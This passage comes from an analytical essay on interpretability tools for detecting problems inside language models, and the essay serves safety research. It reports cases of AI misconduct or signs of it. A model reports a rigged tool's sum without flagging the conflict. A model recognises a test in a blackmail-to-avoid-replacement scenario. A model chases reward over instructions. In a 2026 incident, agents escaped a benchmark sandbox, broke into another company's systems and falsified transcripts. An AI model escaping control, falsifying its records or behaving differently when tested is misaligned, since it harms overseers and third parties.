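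They then trained the two parts together. The reconstructor learns by regression, with the activation as its target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. A penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour helps keep the text readable. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance. Anthropic reported at least 65% for its 2024 SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet.

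The two parts could have developed a private code. To test for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. Explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the word appeared, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

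In another test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result, and a circuit graph built from sparse features supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

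Opus also faced a scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Its good behaviour there is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a test.

The Russian case shows the method at its best because the researchers could confirm the clue by finding the faulty data. They had no such data to check for the blackmail scenario.

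### When a fluent description is wrong

Training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not the description is true. Given a text about Korean historical records, a verbalizer may name a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. The false name still helps the reconstructor identify the right subject, so training does little to remove it. In the experiments, false claims about the text were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for repeated themes.

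Researchers could measure these errors only because they had the text to compare against. No such reference exists for a claim that the model suspects a test. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might notice that the subject matter resembles a test even if the model under study did not. Its descriptions mentioned tests more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after researchers made the scenarios more realistic. Both results are consistent with either the model or the verbalizer recognising the tests.

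Editing the descriptions provides better evidence. The researchers told Opus in a system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token's activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and adding a random vector had less effect. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the answer. But in a similar test with a rhyming poem, the edit worked only about half the time.

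Describing every token in a chain of thought would also take a lot of computation. If each description is 150 tokens long, the descriptions would be 150 times as long as the chain itself. For now, the method is better suited to investigating selected passages than to continuous monitoring.

### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about its own activations (Transformer Circuits Thread, December 2025). To create a training example, they might put a fact in a system prompt, record an activation later in the conversation and ask what the fact was. An investigator can ask the trained oracle about a specific worry, which a verbalizer with a fixed prompt doesn't allow. But researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know, and they rarely know the answers to the most important ones,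 such as whether a model intends to deceive.

The Jacobian lens translates an activation into tokens. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a middle-layer activation directly by the unembedding matrix, as if no layers remained. The Jacobian lens also allows for what later layers usually do. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in a later activation changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. In outline, the lens averages this matrix over many positions in text and computes

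$$\text{token scores} = W_U\,\bar{J}_l\,\mathbf{h}^l$$

where $\mathbf{h}^l$ is the activation at layer $l$, $\bar{J}_l$ is the average Jacobian from that layer and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. High scores suggest which words the activation is pushing the model towards, even if it never writes them.

The average can be noisy. If ten positions in a thousand have irrelevant Jacobians 100 times as large as the rest, they contribute about as much as the other 990. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this problem by grouping similar activations, computing a Jacobian for each group and learning a weight for each group, which mostly meant discarding the bad ones. This version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

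| Method | What it keeps from sparse features | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | Learning without labels, by rebuilding activations from a simpler description | The fixed dictionary, and the exact contribution of each part |
| Activation oracle | The assumption that activations hold readable information | The dictionary, rebuilding, and learning without labels |
| Jacobian lens | Concepts as directions | Sparsity and learned concepts, since every label is a token |
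| Weight-sparse model | Sparsity, applied to connections as well | The ability to explain the original model directly |

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* presents predictive concept decoders, which pass an activation through a short list of learned concepts before a language model answers questions about it. Natural language autoencoders describe an activation but not the computation that produced it, so Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a version that describes what happens between two layers.

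### Can AI do the reading?

In 2025, Goodfire guessed that fewer than 150 people worked full time on interpretability. The field's small size matters less if AI does most of the work, and Goodfire reported promising results that year from using agents in its own research.

The clearest published success is an audit in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the model that Anthropic had given a hidden objective in 2025. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could find it without the training data. This partly answers the objection that searching the data would have worked as well as an SAE.

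Agents can also find useful neurons without labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) chose neurons using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

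Agents have done worse at judging which explanation is true, as when Claude Opus 4.7 tried to tell from example texts and promoted tokens which feature mattered. This limits how much faster agents can make the whole process. If they do a share $a$ of the work $s$ times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

With agents ten times as fast, $S$ is 1.8 if they do half the work and 3.6 if they do 80%. If AI progress as a whole is twice as fast as before, interpretability would speed up by less than that in the first case and by more in the second.

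Faster growth in capabilities could still favor interpretability if stronger models are also better at describing model internals. A verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it improves whenever that model does. Of the three Claude models tested, Opus 4.6 was the most capable. Its autoencoder explained the least variance but did best on four of five tests of how informative its descriptions were. This is mildly encouraging, although the three differed in how much training they received.

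A copy may share the original's blind spots and possibly its motives, so it would be safer if a weaker, more trusted model could interpret the original. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that it can, because different models converge on similar representations of the world. This may hold for common concepts, but convergence helps least with strategies or ideas that only the stronger model has learned, and safety investigators would most want help with those.

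For now, growth in model capabilities probably helps interpretability researchers find clues more than it hinders them, because agents can generate and sort far more hypotheses than people can. But it probably makes reliable detection harder overall, because stronger models do more reasoning without writing it down and validation still depends heavily on human judgment.

### Checking the results

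Researchers can test a detection method on models with a deliberately planted problem, since they know what the method should find. Showing that a method is reliable takes many such models, and the hidden-objective audit used one. If a method finds the problem in 30 out of 30 models, its true success rate could still be as low as about 90%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at least 99%, at the same confidence level, takes 299 successes with no failures.

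Planted problems may also be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers usually create them with brief extra training on a narrow theme, which can leave a concentrated trace in the activations. An objective that develops over months of reinforcement learning might leave a more diffuse trace.

False alarms matter as much as missed cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a transcript as showing test awareness if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens did. If each description had an independent 1% chance of showing it wrongly, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged. In practice, the rule flagged only two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, and both were about designing evaluations. That is a good result, but with so few transcripts the true rate could be as high as 14%. At that rate, a company monitoring a million conversations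 a day would have to review 140,000.

### Will it happen in time?

An incident in July 2026 shows that interpretability methods also have to be in use. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those that METR evaluated. Nobody could run the main model again, and the published reports don't mention anyone examining its activations.

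Henry concludes that nobody read the model, not that it couldn't be read. The incident therefore provides little evidence about how well current methods work, and it doesn't show that reading activations was necessary. According to OpenAI, its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running.

Timing is the weakest premise in the case for a full account of a frontier model. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would grow between threefold and 32-fold over the 6 to 18 months that Lindsey allows, and a new method would have to work on the resulting models. Interpretability already provides clues, and detecting several named problems by 2028 seems realistic because companies are now working on detection directly and have real cases to test it on. A full account before 2030 seems unlikely without a form of weight-sparse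 training that needs much less compute, or a comparable breakthrough.

Developers could also give interpretability more time. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security work could keep up. A pause on release gives researchers longer to examine a finished model before the public uses it. It gives them less extra time before the next model if the company keeps using its unreleased models for research.

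Amodei's deadline is at most 13 months away. To show that it has met the goal, Anthropic would need a list of the problems that matter, detection and false-alarm rates for most of them, and tests on problems that the method's designers didn't know about in advance. The published results come closest to this standard for models' awareness of being tested, but even there researchers can't directly observe whether the model was aware.
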